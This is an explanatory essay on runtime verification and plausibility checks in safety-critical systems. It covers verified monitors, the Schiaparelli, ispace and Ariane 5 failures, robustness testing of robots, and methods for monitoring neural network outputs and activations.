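Engineers have to get events out of a system without disturbing its timing. Weiss and colleagues estimate that an ordinary print statement takes several milliseconds of processor time, while a message through a special tracing circuit on an Arm chip takes hundreds of nanoseconds, so the print statement is roughly ten thousand times as slow.

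The recording circuits in modern processors avoid most of this delay but produce a lot of data. An uncompressed list of instruction addresses from a 1 GHz processor would take 32 gigabits per second. Even after the chip compresses this to 1 gigabit per second or less, an external recorder typically has room for only a few seconds. A monitor that reads the record as it arrives can stop the recording when a rule is violated, so engineers keep the few seconds before the violation.

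Noise can also corrupt the sequence of events before it reaches the monitor. Ferguson and colleagues distinguish four kinds of noise: events can be repeated, lost, swapped or changed into different events. They note that messages from NASA's Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order, and that missing data from drones can produce false readings, so engineers have to adjust the monitors by hand.

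The lift monitor tolerates some kinds of noise better than others. Repeated events do no harm, because a second "closed" report leaves the monitor in "ready". If a "closed" report is lost, or arrives just after the lift starts, the monitor raises a false alarm. A missing "stop" is more dangerous because the monitor stays in "ready" and raises no alarm if the lift then starts with its doors open. Ferguson and colleagues' logic can express which rules are immune to which kinds of noise, so designers could in principle use it to find such weaknesses before building a monitor.

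If a monitor can detect that an event is missing, it can estimate what the event was. In *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions*, Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2026) describe an imaginary Mars rover that should receive a message from Earth every 30 minutes. While the rover is acting on its own, 90% of messages are routine "pings", 3% are orders to stop and the rest are orders to change speed. If one message is missing, there is a 3% chance that it was an order to stop. If ten in a row are missing, the chance that all ten were pings is only 35%.

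The same method can reduce overhead, because engineers can deliberately skip some events and have the monitor estimate them. However, the estimates depend on the model's probabilities, which Ancona and colleagues chose for illustration. A real team would have to estimate these probabilities from past messages, which may be a poor guide once something has gone wrong.

Fisman and Sudit (2025) point out in *Runtime Consultants* that an alert may come too late to be useful. They propose a program that recommends the next action at every step to help the system avoid violations. For the lift rule, while the monitor is in "waiting", the program would recommend any action except starting. If the system doesn't follow a recommendation, the program bases its next one on the resulting state.

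Fisman and Sudit prove mathematically that, for most common goals, a monitor that recommends the system's next action needs only constant time per step after some preparation. The method only helps if the system can choose that action. For example, a monitor could recommend that a lift stay where it is, but it couldn't help with a worn latch, because the system can't choose whether the latch holds.

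### Who checks the monitor

A faulty monitor can miss real problems or interrupt a system that is working correctly. Finkbeiner, Oswald and colleagues consider this a minor risk for simple LTL rules, because engineers can prove that a small state machine matches its rule (*Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications*, 2020). Languages with arithmetic and stored values need more complicated monitors. For Lola, one of these languages, Finkbeiner and colleagues built a compiler that produces each monitor with the annotations a proof tool needs. With every set of rules they tried, they either proved the monitor correct or found an error in the rules.

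*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between validating a monitor, or showing that its rules express what the engineers wanted, and verifying it, or showing that the final program follows those rules. The paper deals with verification for Copilot, a monitoring language that NASA uses for experimental drones and rovers. Copilot turns rules into a C program. For each monitor, the researchers' tool proves that the rules and the C program start in matching states, and that every step from matching states leads to matching states.

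While developing the tool, they found several bugs in Copilot itself, including unsafe uses of memory. One bug involved the function that gives the sign of a number. For zero, Copilot's definition gave 0 but the C program gave 1, so an alarm for positive vertical speed could have gone off while a drone sat on the ground.

The proof assumes that the C compiler is correct. By default, it checks only that the rules and the program do the same decimal arithmetic in the same order, so a rule that gives bad answers because of rounding will pass.

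NASA's Langley Research Center has flown monitors verified in this way on drones. The monitors warn of potentially dangerous mode changes before they happen, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal.

### R2U2 on a satellite and a robot

In *Runtime Verification Triggers Real-time, Autonomous Fault Recovery on the CySat-I*, Aurandt, Jones and Rozier put R2U2 on a small satellite that students at Iowa State University designed. About a quarter of such satellites fail, and power systems account for roughly a third of the failures. The researchers wrote 22 rules for the power system, most of them simple. For example, whenever the radio is on after the first half hour, its 3.3-volt supply must be on too.

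They then staged mock launches on the ground and introduced eight different faults, for instance by switching off a power supply. The satellite recovered from all eight. The researchers already had rules for these faults, so the result mainly shows that the monitor and the recovery software worked together.

During the mock launches, R2U2 also revealed a potential error that nobody had planted. It was in the part of the manufacturer's firmware that monitors drops in voltage, and the manufacturer investigated it further. The rule about voltage drops requires only that a counter of these drops has the same value as it had five seconds earlier.

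Kempa and colleagues needed more elaborate rules for Robonaut2, a humanoid robot on the International Space Station. A position sensor in a leg joint sometimes started up with an error of about 120 degrees. The robot's software treated the wrong reading as a sign of a dangerous force on the joint and froze the robot until ground controllers found the cause. Each joint has two such sensors and an encoder that measures the motor's rotation, and the researchers wanted the monitor to identify the faulty sensor.

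Their first rule, based on the robot team's description of the fault, was that if the two sensors differed by more than 1 radian (57 degrees), the one that disagreed with the encoder was wrong. Then a Robonaut2 on Earth developed the same fault, and the recording showed the encoder jumping to an impossible 998 radians. The encoder therefore couldn't be used to identify the wrong sensor during this fault.

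The revised rule divides the joint's range into six regions and attributes the fault to whichever sensor changes region when the encoder jumps. It needs 100 monitor instructions instead of 14. When the researchers played recorded faults through real Robonaut2 hardware, the monitor caught them without false alarms. That is encouraging, but the recordings covered only one type of fault.

The monitor also increased logic use on the chip that controls the joint from 51% to 80%, and memory use from 2 to 27 of the chip's 32 blocks.

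### Are elaborate rules worth the trouble?

A reasonable objection is that complicated temporal rules are themselves likely to be wrong. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) calls writing the requirements the biggest bottleneck in using runtime verification. The lift rule involves only three events but needed two corrections, and Robonaut2's first rule failed even though it came from people who knew the robot well.

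Even the published version of Robonaut2's revised rule seems to contain an error. The formula for the second sensor uses the first sensor's position where it should check whether the second has moved. This is probably a misprint, since the hardware tests succeeded. Taken literally, though, the formula would report a fault in the second sensor when the first one jumped, and few readers would notice the mistake.

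Simple rules can be wrong too. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) describes monitors for a robot that grasps spent rocket stages in space. One of its 20 formal requirements is that the vehicle's position must not equal the target's. If the monitor compares measured coordinates exactly, it will almost never detect a violation, because two positions a millimetre apart are still unequal. It would be better to require a minimum distance. This mistake is much easier to spot than one in a formula with several nested operators.

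A trivial check would also have detected the recorded Robonaut2 fault. The revised rule includes the condition that the encoder reads more than 100 radians, and that condition alone would have raised an alarm when the encoder read 998. But Robonaut2 already stopped when it detected a possible fault. It couldn't identify the faulty sensor without a rule that compared positions before and after the jump.

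It therefore makes sense to start with trivial checks and add ones that remember earlier events only where the order of events matters or where engineers need a diagnosis. Schwenger recommends testing rules on recorded or simulated runs in which engineers have marked when they expect an alarm. Kempa and colleagues also used a solver to prove that their rules could fail, which excludes vacuous ones. Neither precaution would have exposed the false assumption about Robonaut2's encoder before somebody had recorded the real fault.

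## Plausibility checks in control systems and the response when one fails

A plausibility check is an assertion that a measured or calculated physical quantity is possible, given the laws of physics and the previous value. Control engineers need these checks because a controller acts on its readings immediately, so a false reading can open a valve or switch off an engine. When an assertion fails in an overnight software test, the program can stop and wait for a programmer, but a spacecraft falling towards a planet can't, so its designers have to choose the response in advance. Bad choices of response contributed to the loss of two landers and a rocket.

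### How Schiaparelli crashed

The European Space Agency (ESA) sent the Schiaparelli lander to Mars in 2016 to practise landing before a larger mission. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the public version of the inquiry board's report, reconstructs the 19 October descent almost second by second.

An inertial measurement unit measured how fast the lander was rotating, and the software added up these rates to estimate the lander's attitude, the direction it was pointing. A radar measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis. To convert that distance into an altitude, the software needed the angle between the axis and vertical.

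At 14:45:23 the lander opened its parachute at about twice the speed of sound. This made the lander swing back and forth about 2.5 times a second, and for a moment it rotated faster than the unit could measure, a condition known as saturation. The unit raised a flag to report this. While the flag was up, the software used the highest measurable rate, always in the same direction, although the lander was swinging both ways. By the end of this period the attitude estimate was wrong by about 165 degrees, which put the lander almost upside down in the software's model.

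The engineers expected the flag to stay up for 15 milliseconds, but it stayed up far longer. Nobody had tested saturation after the unit arrived from its supplier. As an illustration, if the highest measurable rate were 150 degrees per second, the software would have added 2.25 degrees in 15 milliseconds but 165 degrees in 1.1 seconds. Tolker-Nielsen concludes that the landing would probably have succeeded with a 15-millisecond flag.

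The mistake did no harm for more than a minute. The swinging died down, and the lander descended normally under its parachute, within about 3 degrees of vertical. It dropped its front heat shield at 14:46:03 and switched on the radar 16 seconds later. In simplified form, with one radar beam instead of several, the software then calculated the altitude *h* as

*h* = *r* cos *θ*,

where *r* is the distance that the radar measured and *θ* is the estimated angle between the lander's axis and the vertical. For a distance of 3.7 km, the formula gives these altitudes:

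| Estimated angle | Cosine | Calculated altitude |
|---|---|---|
| 3° | 0.999 | 3.69 km |
| 30° | 0.866 | 3.20 km |
| 60° | 0.500 | 1.85 km |
| 90° | 0 | 0 km |
| 165° | −0.966 | −3.57 km |

The software calculated that the lander was about 3.6 km underground. The lander was programmed to release its parachute and rear cover once the calculated altitude fell below a certain limit, so it released them at 14:46:49. Its thrusters started two seconds later.

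The software was designed to switch off the thrusters when the lander's energy per kilogram, *gh* + *v*²/2, fell below a limit. Gravity on Mars is about 3.7 m/s², so an altitude of −3,570 metres contributes about −13,200 joules. Even at 150 m/s, the speed at which the lander hit the ground, *v*²/2 adds only 11,250 joules. The total was therefore far below the limit, and the software stopped the thrusters after 3 seconds. They should have fired for 30 seconds, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. Schiaparelli fell the remaining 3.7 km and crashed at 14:47:28.

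### The checks the board recommended

The software had no check on whether the calculated altitude was plausible. The board recommended adding several, including these:

- The estimated attitude is possible.
- Altitude is never negative.
- Vertical acceleration during the final descent is never greater than gravity.
- Altitude does not change from 3.7 km to a negative value in one second.
- Altitude or acceleration roughly follows the profile that engineers calculated before the flight.

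The acceleration check works because the parachute and the thrusters can only slow the fall. If the software calculates that the lander is accelerating downwards faster than gravity would pull it, something in the calculation is wrong.

The rule against negative altitudes is a trivial assertion, and it would have caught this error. But it catches an attitude error only if the estimated angle is more than 90 degrees. At 60 degrees, the calculated altitude would have been half the true one, which would still have looked reasonable. The lander could then have released its parachute too early without the check failing.

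A check on the attitude itself would have been closer to the original error. According to the estimate, the front of the lander was pointing at the sky, yet the radar was receiving echoes from the ground. Comparing events with the planned timeline would also have helped. The expected landing time was 14:48:05, so thrusters that needed to run for 30 seconds should have started at about 14:47:35, but they started 44 seconds early.

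### A failed check that made no difference

Schiaparelli did have a check that detected the problem. Once the radar was on, the software compared its readings of changes in speed and altitude with those from the inertial measurement unit. The readings disagreed for more than five seconds. The software then started using the radar anyway, as its designers had intended, because the lander couldn't land without it.

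The designers had assumed that any disagreement would come from a faulty radar, so the software had no response to a wrong attitude estimate. The software combined a correct distance with an incorrect angle, and the lander released its parachute three seconds later.

Schiaparelli's designers were right that the lander could not land without its radar, but they were wrong to decide in advance which of the two sources to doubt. If two values are inconsistent, at least one is wrong, but identifying which one takes further evidence. Schiaparelli had some, including acceleration measurements, the time since each event and the fact that the radar was receiving echoes.

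The board believed that a soft landing might still have been possible after the attitude error. The software could have used the radar to make a new estimate of the lander's tilt, then switched to a landing mode that relied on it. Nobody had written such a mode, so the board recommended back-up modes as well as checks. If the designers had added the rule against negative altitudes but kept the same response, to wait five seconds and carry on, the lander would still have crashed.

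Part of the reason was that a shortage of funds had led the project to replace duplicated electronics with a single set, and pressure to meet the 2016 launch date encouraged shortcuts in planning for failures. The board thought recovery plans were still useful for a lander without duplicate parts, because its different instruments partly measured the same things.

### A true reading that looked impossible

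In April 2023 the Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander after the lander's software rejected a working altimeter. ispace (2023) reports that the lander was approaching its landing site inside a crater when it passed over the rim, a cliff about 3 km high. The measured altitude suddenly rose, as it should have, because the ground had dropped away.

The software compared each altimeter measurement with its own estimate of the altitude. It treated the large difference as a sensor fault and ignored the altimeter from then on. When the estimate reached zero, the lander was still about 5 km up. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell. SpaceNews gives the impact speed as more than 100 m/s. This fits a 5 km fall in the Moon's gravity of 1.62 m/s², which would produce a speed of √(2 × 1.62 × 5,000) ≈ 127 m/s, ignoring the small initial speed.

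The filter was a deliberate protection against broken sensors. It resembles one of the checks that the Schiaparelli board recommended, the rule that altitude can't change by several kilometres in a second. Physics limits how fast a lander can move, but its height above the ground can change much faster if it flies over a cliff, so a limit that is safe over a plain can reject correct readings over a crater rim. A rule against negative altitudes doesn't have this weakness, because a flying lander is above the ground whatever the terrain.

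ispace had originally planned to land on a plain with few craters. It changed the site after finishing its critical design review in February 2021, and its later simulations didn't adequately represent the terrain on the new route. An assumption that had been reasonable when the engineers designed the filter was no longer true.

The response also made the mistake permanent. Software could instead ignore a sudden jump at first, then accept the new level if the next hundred readings agree with each other and with the lander's motion. That would distinguish a cliff from a brief glitch, though not from a sensor that had developed a constant 3 km error.

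The software could also have caught the problem later. A lander descending at 1 m/s with an estimated altitude of zero should touch the ground almost immediately. If it hasn't done so after ten seconds, the estimate is wrong, and the software could go back to using the altimeter. It would have needed to do this quickly, because the lander was still 5 km up and would have taken 83 minutes to descend at 1 m/s. The lander would have had to descend faster and then brake a second time, and it may not have had enough fuel left for both.

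ispace's second lander shows why the company worried about its sensors. It crashed in June 2025 after its laser rangefinder took too long to produce valid measurements, so the lander couldn't slow down enough, according to ispace (2025). The instrument gave no altitude until the lander was less than half a mile up, as Sookdeo (2025), in *Japan's ispace blames 'hard landing' on moon on Laser Range Finder*, reports. Removing the filter from the first lander would have saved it from the cliff but left it exposed to faulty readings.

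### Ariane 5 and the decision to shut down

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 39 seconds into its launch sequence. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the accident to a number that was too large for the memory reserved for it.

Ariane 5 had two inertial reference systems, which measured its attitude and movement. One was a back-up for the other, and their hardware and software were identical. The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Part of it aligned the system before launch and had no purpose in flight, but continued to run for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4, this let operators restart an interrupted countdown quickly, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure and didn't need the feature.

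The alignment software converted a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value was too large to convert and the processor raised an exception, a built-in signal that an operation has failed. The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an exception but protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They thought physical limits or a wide safety margin would keep the other three within range, but there is no evidence that anyone checked this against Ariane 5's flight path.

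The system's response to the exception destroyed the rocket. The specification required the system to report any exception, save the details and shut down its processor. The back-up shut down first, and the active system followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The active system then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that hadn't happened, and air pressure tore the rocket apart.

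Shutting down makes sense if the only likely cause of an exception is a random hardware fault, because a second unit will seldom break at the same moment. It is the wrong response to a design error in software that both units share. Lions points out that the response switched off two healthy units. Nothing in the flight depended on the value that triggered it.

A plausibility check in the main computer might have rejected the diagnostic data, since a rocket can't turn far in a few hundredths of a second. But with both reference systems off, the computer would have had no current attitude to use instead. The board recommended that no sensor ever stop sending its best available data. ESA (1996) responded with a list of corrections that included turning off the alignment function after lift-off and no longer shutting down the processor when it detects a fault.

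### Choosing a response

Stopping is the simplest response, and it suits machines that are safe when they stand still. A factory robot can usually stop if a check fails, but a rocket can't. Even a slow machine on the ground can create a danger by stopping in the wrong place, as when a delivery robot in Pittsburgh blocked a wheelchair user's way out of the road.

Restarting can clear a temporary error from a computer's memory. The controller then has to rebuild its data about the outside world, which may be impossible while the machine is moving. Lions rules out a restart for Ariane 5 because the system couldn't easily recalculate the rocket's attitude in flight. A restart also achieves little if the same conditions will trigger the fault again.

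Recording the violation and carrying on would have been the right response on Ariane 5, where the value was irrelevant. On Schiaparelli, carrying on led to the crash because everything that followed depended on the altitude. Designers therefore need to know what uses each value before they decide how to respond when it is wrong, rather than applying a single rule to all exceptions, as on Ariane 5.

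Another option is to switch to a simpler controller. In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complicated controller normally runs the machine because it performs better. A second controller only has to keep the machine safe, and is simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. A third component, also simple, monitors the machine's state and selects which controller runs it.

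The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. A lift travelling at 1.5 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² needs about 1.1 metres to stop. But if the monitor checks the lift every 0.1 seconds, a faulty main controller could accelerate it for that long before the next check. At an acceleration of 1 m/s², the lift would travel another 0.155 metres and reach 1.6 m/s, and would then need 1.28 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to hand over control when the lift is still about 1.44 metres from the end of its shaft, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. If it only checked that the lift hadn't reached the end of the shaft, the check would fail too late for the simple controller to stop the lift in time.

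In slides for a NASA workshop on autonomy, Koopman (2018) proposes a similar division for machines with learned components. Engineers develop a simple checker to a high standard of safety, and it enforces limits on the learned component, which they can't verify to the same standard. This reduces the amount of software that has to be almost perfect.

The simple controller and the monitor still need correct information. On Schiaparelli, a back-up controller with the same attitude estimate would also have calculated a negative altitude. A lander has fewer safe options than a lift, which can brake and wait. Even the simplest controller that could land Schiaparelli would have needed to measure altitude and fire the thrusters at the right time.

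### The cost of false alarms

Even a very reliable check will occasionally fail when nothing is wrong, and large systems have many checks. Suppose a machine has 500, and each one raises a false alarm once in 100,000 hours. Together they raise

500 × 1/100,000 = 0.005 false alarms per hour,

or one every 200 hours. The chance of at least one during a 10-hour trip is about 5%. A company with 1,000 such machines, each working 10 hours a day, would have about 50 false alarms a day.

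If the checks also detect one real fault in every 10,000 hours, one of the company's 51 daily alarms will be real. People who investigate 50 false alarms for every real one will probably start to ignore alarms. To reduce false alarms to one a day, the engineers would have to make each check 50 times as reliable, with one false alarm in 5 million hours.

False alarms also limit how drastic the response can be. Let *q* be the share of alarms that are real, *s* the chance that the response prevents an accident when the alarm is real, and *c* the chance that it causes an equally bad accident when the alarm is false. If every real fault would otherwise cause an accident, the response does more good than harm only if

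*qs* > (1 − *q*)*c*.

With *q* = 1/51 and *s* = 0.5, *c* must be below 1%. Slowing down and pulling over might meet that standard on a quiet road, but switching off a rocket's guidance would not. A mild response can be worthwhile even if most alarms are false, but a drastic one needs very strong evidence of a fault.

Engineers can get stronger evidence by waiting for a check to fail several times in a row. Suppose noise makes one reading in 1,000 fail, and the machine takes 10 readings a second. If a single failure raises the alarm, noise will cause 36 false alarms an hour. Requiring three consecutive failures reduces this to about one every 28,000 hours, if the noise affects each reading independently, and delays the alarm by only 0.2 seconds.

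Waiting doesn't help with errors that last. Over the lunar crater, the mismatch between the rangefinder and the software's estimate would have continued however long the software waited, because the estimate was wrong. Schiaparelli's software waited more than five seconds, long enough to rule out a brief glitch, and then ignored the result.

### Whether to leave assertions on

These cases are relevant to an old dispute among programmers about whether to leave assertions on in a finished product, as Holzmann advises, or switch some of them off, as Firefox does.

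One objection to leaving checks on is that they take up processor time. This mattered on Ariane 5, where the workload limit was one reason for leaving three variables unprotected. But one of those variables caused the exception, which shows the risk of saving time this way.

A more serious objection is that an assertion can turn a harmless error into a disaster. If Ariane 5's software had stored a meaningless number instead of shutting down, the rocket would probably have flown on. But storing a meaningless number would be dangerous for a value the rocket needed, such as its attitude. The fault lay in how the software responded to the failed check, and designers can change that response without removing the check.

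A team can use the same check in development and in the finished product but change the response when it fails. During development, a failure should stop the program at once so that programmers can find the cause. In the finished product, the program can record the failure and use a fallback suited to the value concerned. Leaving the checks in also means that customers receive the program the team tested, with the same timing.

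However, the fallback is extra code, so Meyer's complaint that defensive code creates new ways for a program to fail applies to it. It will also rarely run, so if engineers never test it, its first use may be in an emergency. They can test it by feeding the system false values and checking how it responds.

### Testing robots with bad data

Philip Koopman's group at Carnegie Mellon University has done this. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software*, by Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, describes a tool they used on 17 systems over five years, including humanoid robots, factory arms, and land, sea and air vehicles.

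The components of a robot usually communicate by sending messages over an internal network. The tool intercepts some of these messages and changes them while the robot or a simulation of it is running. For example, it might replace the speed in every message from one sensor for two seconds. The replacements come from a list of values that often cause trouble, such as infinity, the largest possible whole number and NaN ("not a number"), which computers use for the result of an undefined calculation. The other messages pass through unchanged, so the robot can start up and move normally.

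Monitors check for crashes, unresponsive components and violations of safety rules, such as a rule that the robot must never move while its emergency stop is on.

The group analysed more than 150 bugs from 11 of the projects. Many were easy to trigger, and 42% needed only one bad value in one field of one message. But 74 of the 133 bugs that the group could classify in this way also needed ordinary messages before or after the bad one. A tester who sent bad values to a robot that had just been switched on would have missed those 74 bugs.

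Checks for crashes and unresponsive components found 100 of the bugs, about 69%. Many of the systems had no written safety rules to check, so this doesn't mean that such rules are less useful. In one system that had them, 64% of the bugs violated a safety rule without causing a crash or making a component unresponsive.

Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues give more detail about the systems the group tested with safety rules in *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*. On an unmanned ground vehicle, 22 of 27 bugs would have gone unnoticed without the rules. Half of the 22 broke simple rules, such as limits on a single value, and half broke rules that involved time or the vehicle's earlier state. The vehicle was the only mature system with a concrete safety specification, so the 64% figure in the earlier paper probably describes the same vehicle, counted differently.

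The share was much lower for four open-source robots, where safety rules were necessary to find 9 of 34 bugs. The testers had to derive those rules from public documentation and may have missed some that the developers would have considered obvious, so the comparison is weak evidence of how many bugs a full set of rules would find.

Several of the bugs were in the robots' own safety checks. One robot checked whether its speed was greater than a limit. When the speed was NaN, the comparison was false, as any such comparison with NaN is, and the robot kept accelerating. A programmer can avoid this by making the check fail unless "speed is at most the limit" is true. The same precaution applies to altitude, because "altitude is less than zero" is also false when the altitude is NaN.

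Another vehicle obeyed its speed limit going forwards but not in reverse, because its software compared the limit with a negative number. ArduPilot, an open-source system for drones, exceeded its speed limit even without bad data. Its speed was within the limit in each of two directions but not overall. For instance, a drone moving at 4 m/s north and 4 m/s east is travelling at √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 m/s, which exceeds a limit of 5 m/s.

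Timing rules were useful too, even when the testers had to guess the limit. They looked for gaps between messages much longer than normal, such as three times the longest gap in an ordinary run. Investigating such gaps on the unmanned ground vehicle led them to potential infinite loops.

Simple checks on incoming data could have prevented most of the bugs. Hutchison and colleagues estimate that checking single values, for example to reject NaN, could have prevented 58, and that checking whether related values agreed, such as an array's stated size and its actual length, could have prevented 40. Neither method could have prevented another 14. The estimate assumes that the robot has a sensible response to a rejected value, which the two landers lacked.

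The tests also can't show how often robots encounter such values in normal use, because the testers injected them on purpose. Most of the systems in the 2018 analysis were prototypes, and more mature ones might have fewer of these bugs. The group has also monitored an autonomous research vehicle just by listening to its internal network, and found violations of several safety requirements in logs from the vehicle's tests.

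Developers sometimes dismissed the injected values as unrealistic. In one case, the group reported that a bad value could make a robot's arm swing into its own base, but the developers considered the input implausible and ignored the report. They fixed the bug a few weeks later, after they triggered it by accident on the real robot and badly damaged an expensive tool at the end of its arm.

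## What can be asserted about a neural network's behaviour

Every check so far depends on somebody knowing what a value inside the system means. A lift's programmers know which variable holds the floor number, and that it can't jump from 2 to 9. A neural network is harder to check because nobody writes it line by line. It passes its input, such as the pixels of an image, through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number, its activation. Training adjusts the weights, often millions of them, until the network's outputs fit many examples.

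A network therefore has a low level at which engineers can record every activation, but they have no rule to check those activations against.

### Why ordinary assertions don't fit

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) call rules about neuron values "opaque and uninformative" for the safety of a system. An engineer who asserted that neuron 217 must stay below 4 would have no reason for choosing that neuron or that number, and couldn't tell what had gone wrong if the check failed.

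Some trivial assertions test almost nothing. A network that classifies images usually ends with a step called softmax, which turns its last set of numbers into positive scores that add up to 1. An assertion that the scores add up to 1 would pass even if the weights were random, because softmax guarantees that sum. The check could expose an arithmetic fault, such as a NaN, but not a network that has learned the wrong thing.

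Nobody has written down which states of a neural network are legal. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) compares a factory robot with a car's emergency braking system. For the robot, engineers can turn "don't hit anyone" into the low-level rule that the braking distance must be shorter than the distance to any obstacle a laser detects. The car has to stop for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for a moving vehicle, and a simple laser can't tell them apart. A camera image contains enough information to distinguish them, but nobody can express the difference as a rule about pixels. Engineers use a network because they can't write that rule, so they can't check the network against it.

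End-to-end systems also lack the interfaces where engineers used to place checks. In an older design for an automated car, separate components detect objects, predict their movements, plan a path and control the steering. Wherever one component passes data to the next, engineers can add a check, such as one that no pedestrian moves at 60 km/h. An end-to-end system learns to turn sensor data into driving more or less in one piece. Hollander points out that such systems have almost no components, so engineers have to test them mostly from the outside. Developers can also train the network to produce readable outputs, such as a list of nearby objects, but Hollander considers these suspect. If the steering doesn't depend on the list, engineers learn little about the driving by checking it.

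### Outputs that contradict each other

Engineers can check a network's outputs against each other even when they don't know the right answer. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) called such checks model assertions in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*. They had noticed that networks for finding vehicles in video often failed to detect a car in one frame and detected it again in the next. Real cars rarely disappear so briefly, so at least one of the outputs was probably wrong. Their contacts at a company developing automated vehicles had a similar problem, where the outputs of the camera network conflicted with those of the network for lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses.

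A model assertion is a short function that takes recent inputs and outputs and returns a severity score. A score of zero means the function found nothing wrong. For example, an assertion that compares lidar and camera detections counts the lidar boxes that don't overlap any camera box. If the lidar network detects five vehicles and the camera network detects only three of them, the score is 2. The scores don't need to be probabilities, because the method uses them only to rank cases.

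Many of these assertions follow a template. The programmer specifies how to recognise the same object in different outputs, which of its attributes should stay the same, and the shortest time for which it can plausibly appear or disappear. For a network that detects an irregular heartbeat, Kang and colleagues set this time to 30 seconds, because medical guidelines require at least that much signal for a diagnosis. Each of the six assertions they tested took at most 60 lines of code.

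For each assertion, the researchers examined 50 flagged cases by hand. The network had made a mistake in 88% to 100% of them, depending on the assertion. With only 50 cases, the true rate of false alarms could be a few per cent even if every case examined was a mistake. The network made some of these mistakes with high confidence, so a check for low confidence alone would have missed them.

These figures don't measure how many mistakes the assertions missed. A smaller experiment, on labels that people had made for a commercial service, suggests that they can miss many. Of 469 boxes, 32 had the wrong label, and an assertion that an object keeps the same label from frame to frame caught 4 of those. It can't catch a consistent mistake, such as labelling the same van as a car in every frame.

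The flagged cases were also useful for training. When a car vanished for one frame, software could estimate its position from the neighbouring frames, add the missing box and retrain the network on the corrected frame, without new human labels. Kang and colleagues did this with 750 flagged frames and 250 random ones. The network's score on a standard 0-to-100 scale of detection accuracy rose from 34.4 to 49.9. The same approach raised a vehicle detector's score from 10.6 to 14.1 and the heartbeat network's accuracy from 70.7% to 72.1%. The video network had been trained on still photographs, so part of its gain may have come from training on footage from the relevant camera. In a separate test with human labels, an algorithm that used assertions to choose frames reached a target accuracy with 40% fewer labels than random selection.

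Somebody still had to think of each assertion. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) introduces Fixy, a system that reduces this work by learning what is normal from a company's existing labels. An engineer writes a few lines of code to measure something, such as the speed of an object, and Fixy estimates how common each value is, so a car at 300 miles per hour would look suspicious.

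Fixy can also find objects that human labellers missed, by looking for unlabelled objects that a detection network tracks smoothly and with a plausible size and speed. On a public dataset from Lyft, 69% of its top ten suggestions were real omissions, compared with 32% to 39% for a hand-written assertion. In a 15-second scene that experts had searched exhaustively, it found 18 of 24 missing objects. It also caught network errors that the 2020 assertions had missed, such as a box that never disappears but changes implausibly from frame to frame. However, Fixy learns from labels that may themselves be wrong, and the researchers found errors in 32 of the 46 Lyft scenes. It may also treat an unusual vehicle as a mistake.

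More recent work tries to extend such checks to longer sequences of events. Suppose a robot must pick up a cup before it pours. An ordinary monitor would need another network to decide from the camera image whether the robot is holding the cup. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, consider this extra step brittle. They apply temporal logic directly to embeddings, the lists of numbers a trained network uses to represent its input. In several robot handling tasks, their monitor's verdicts closely matched the correct ones. The rule then depends on how well the embedding separates the situations that matter, and nobody specified that separation either.

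### Ranges and patterns inside the network

If nobody can state which activations are legal, a monitor can record the ones that occur on training data and flag anything else. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes such a monitor for a common kind of neuron, which outputs zero unless its total input is positive and so is either on or off. For each class, such as the handwritten digit 7, the monitor stores the on/off pattern of every training image of that class that the network classified correctly. If the network later classifies an image as a 7 but the image's pattern isn't among those stored for 7, the monitor raises a warning. Engineers can make the monitor less strict by also accepting patterns that differ from a stored one in one or two neurons.

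*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) records the range of values that neurons take for training inputs of each class. In its small example, one neuron stays between 0 and 0.04 for every training input of a certain class, and another stays between 0.27 and 0.39. Together the ranges form a box. If the network assigns a new input to that class when the neurons' values are 0.2 and 0.35, the monitor rejects the answer because 0.2 is above the first neuron's range, which puts the pair outside the box.

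Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor by training networks on some of the classes in a dataset and then running them on all of the classes. Larger boxes reduced false warnings but missed more unfamiliar images. Boxes on four layers caught more unfamiliar images than a tighter shape on one layer, gave fewer false warnings, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. The researchers stress that a point inside a box does not prove the input is familiar, because an unfamiliar input can land there too. According to *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), later versions have used more flexible boundaries and thresholds to filter out unfamiliar inputs better.

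A recent version, *RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026), counts how many neurons are out of range. It ignores the most extreme values when setting each neuron's range, so that a few bad training examples don't stretch it. The paper reports results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. On 12 tabular datasets, the method averaged at least 0.79, compared with 0.76 for the best alternative. On images it reached about 0.94 to 0.97, but the abnormal images were pictures of space and optical illusions, which look very different from the everyday photographs the network was trained on.

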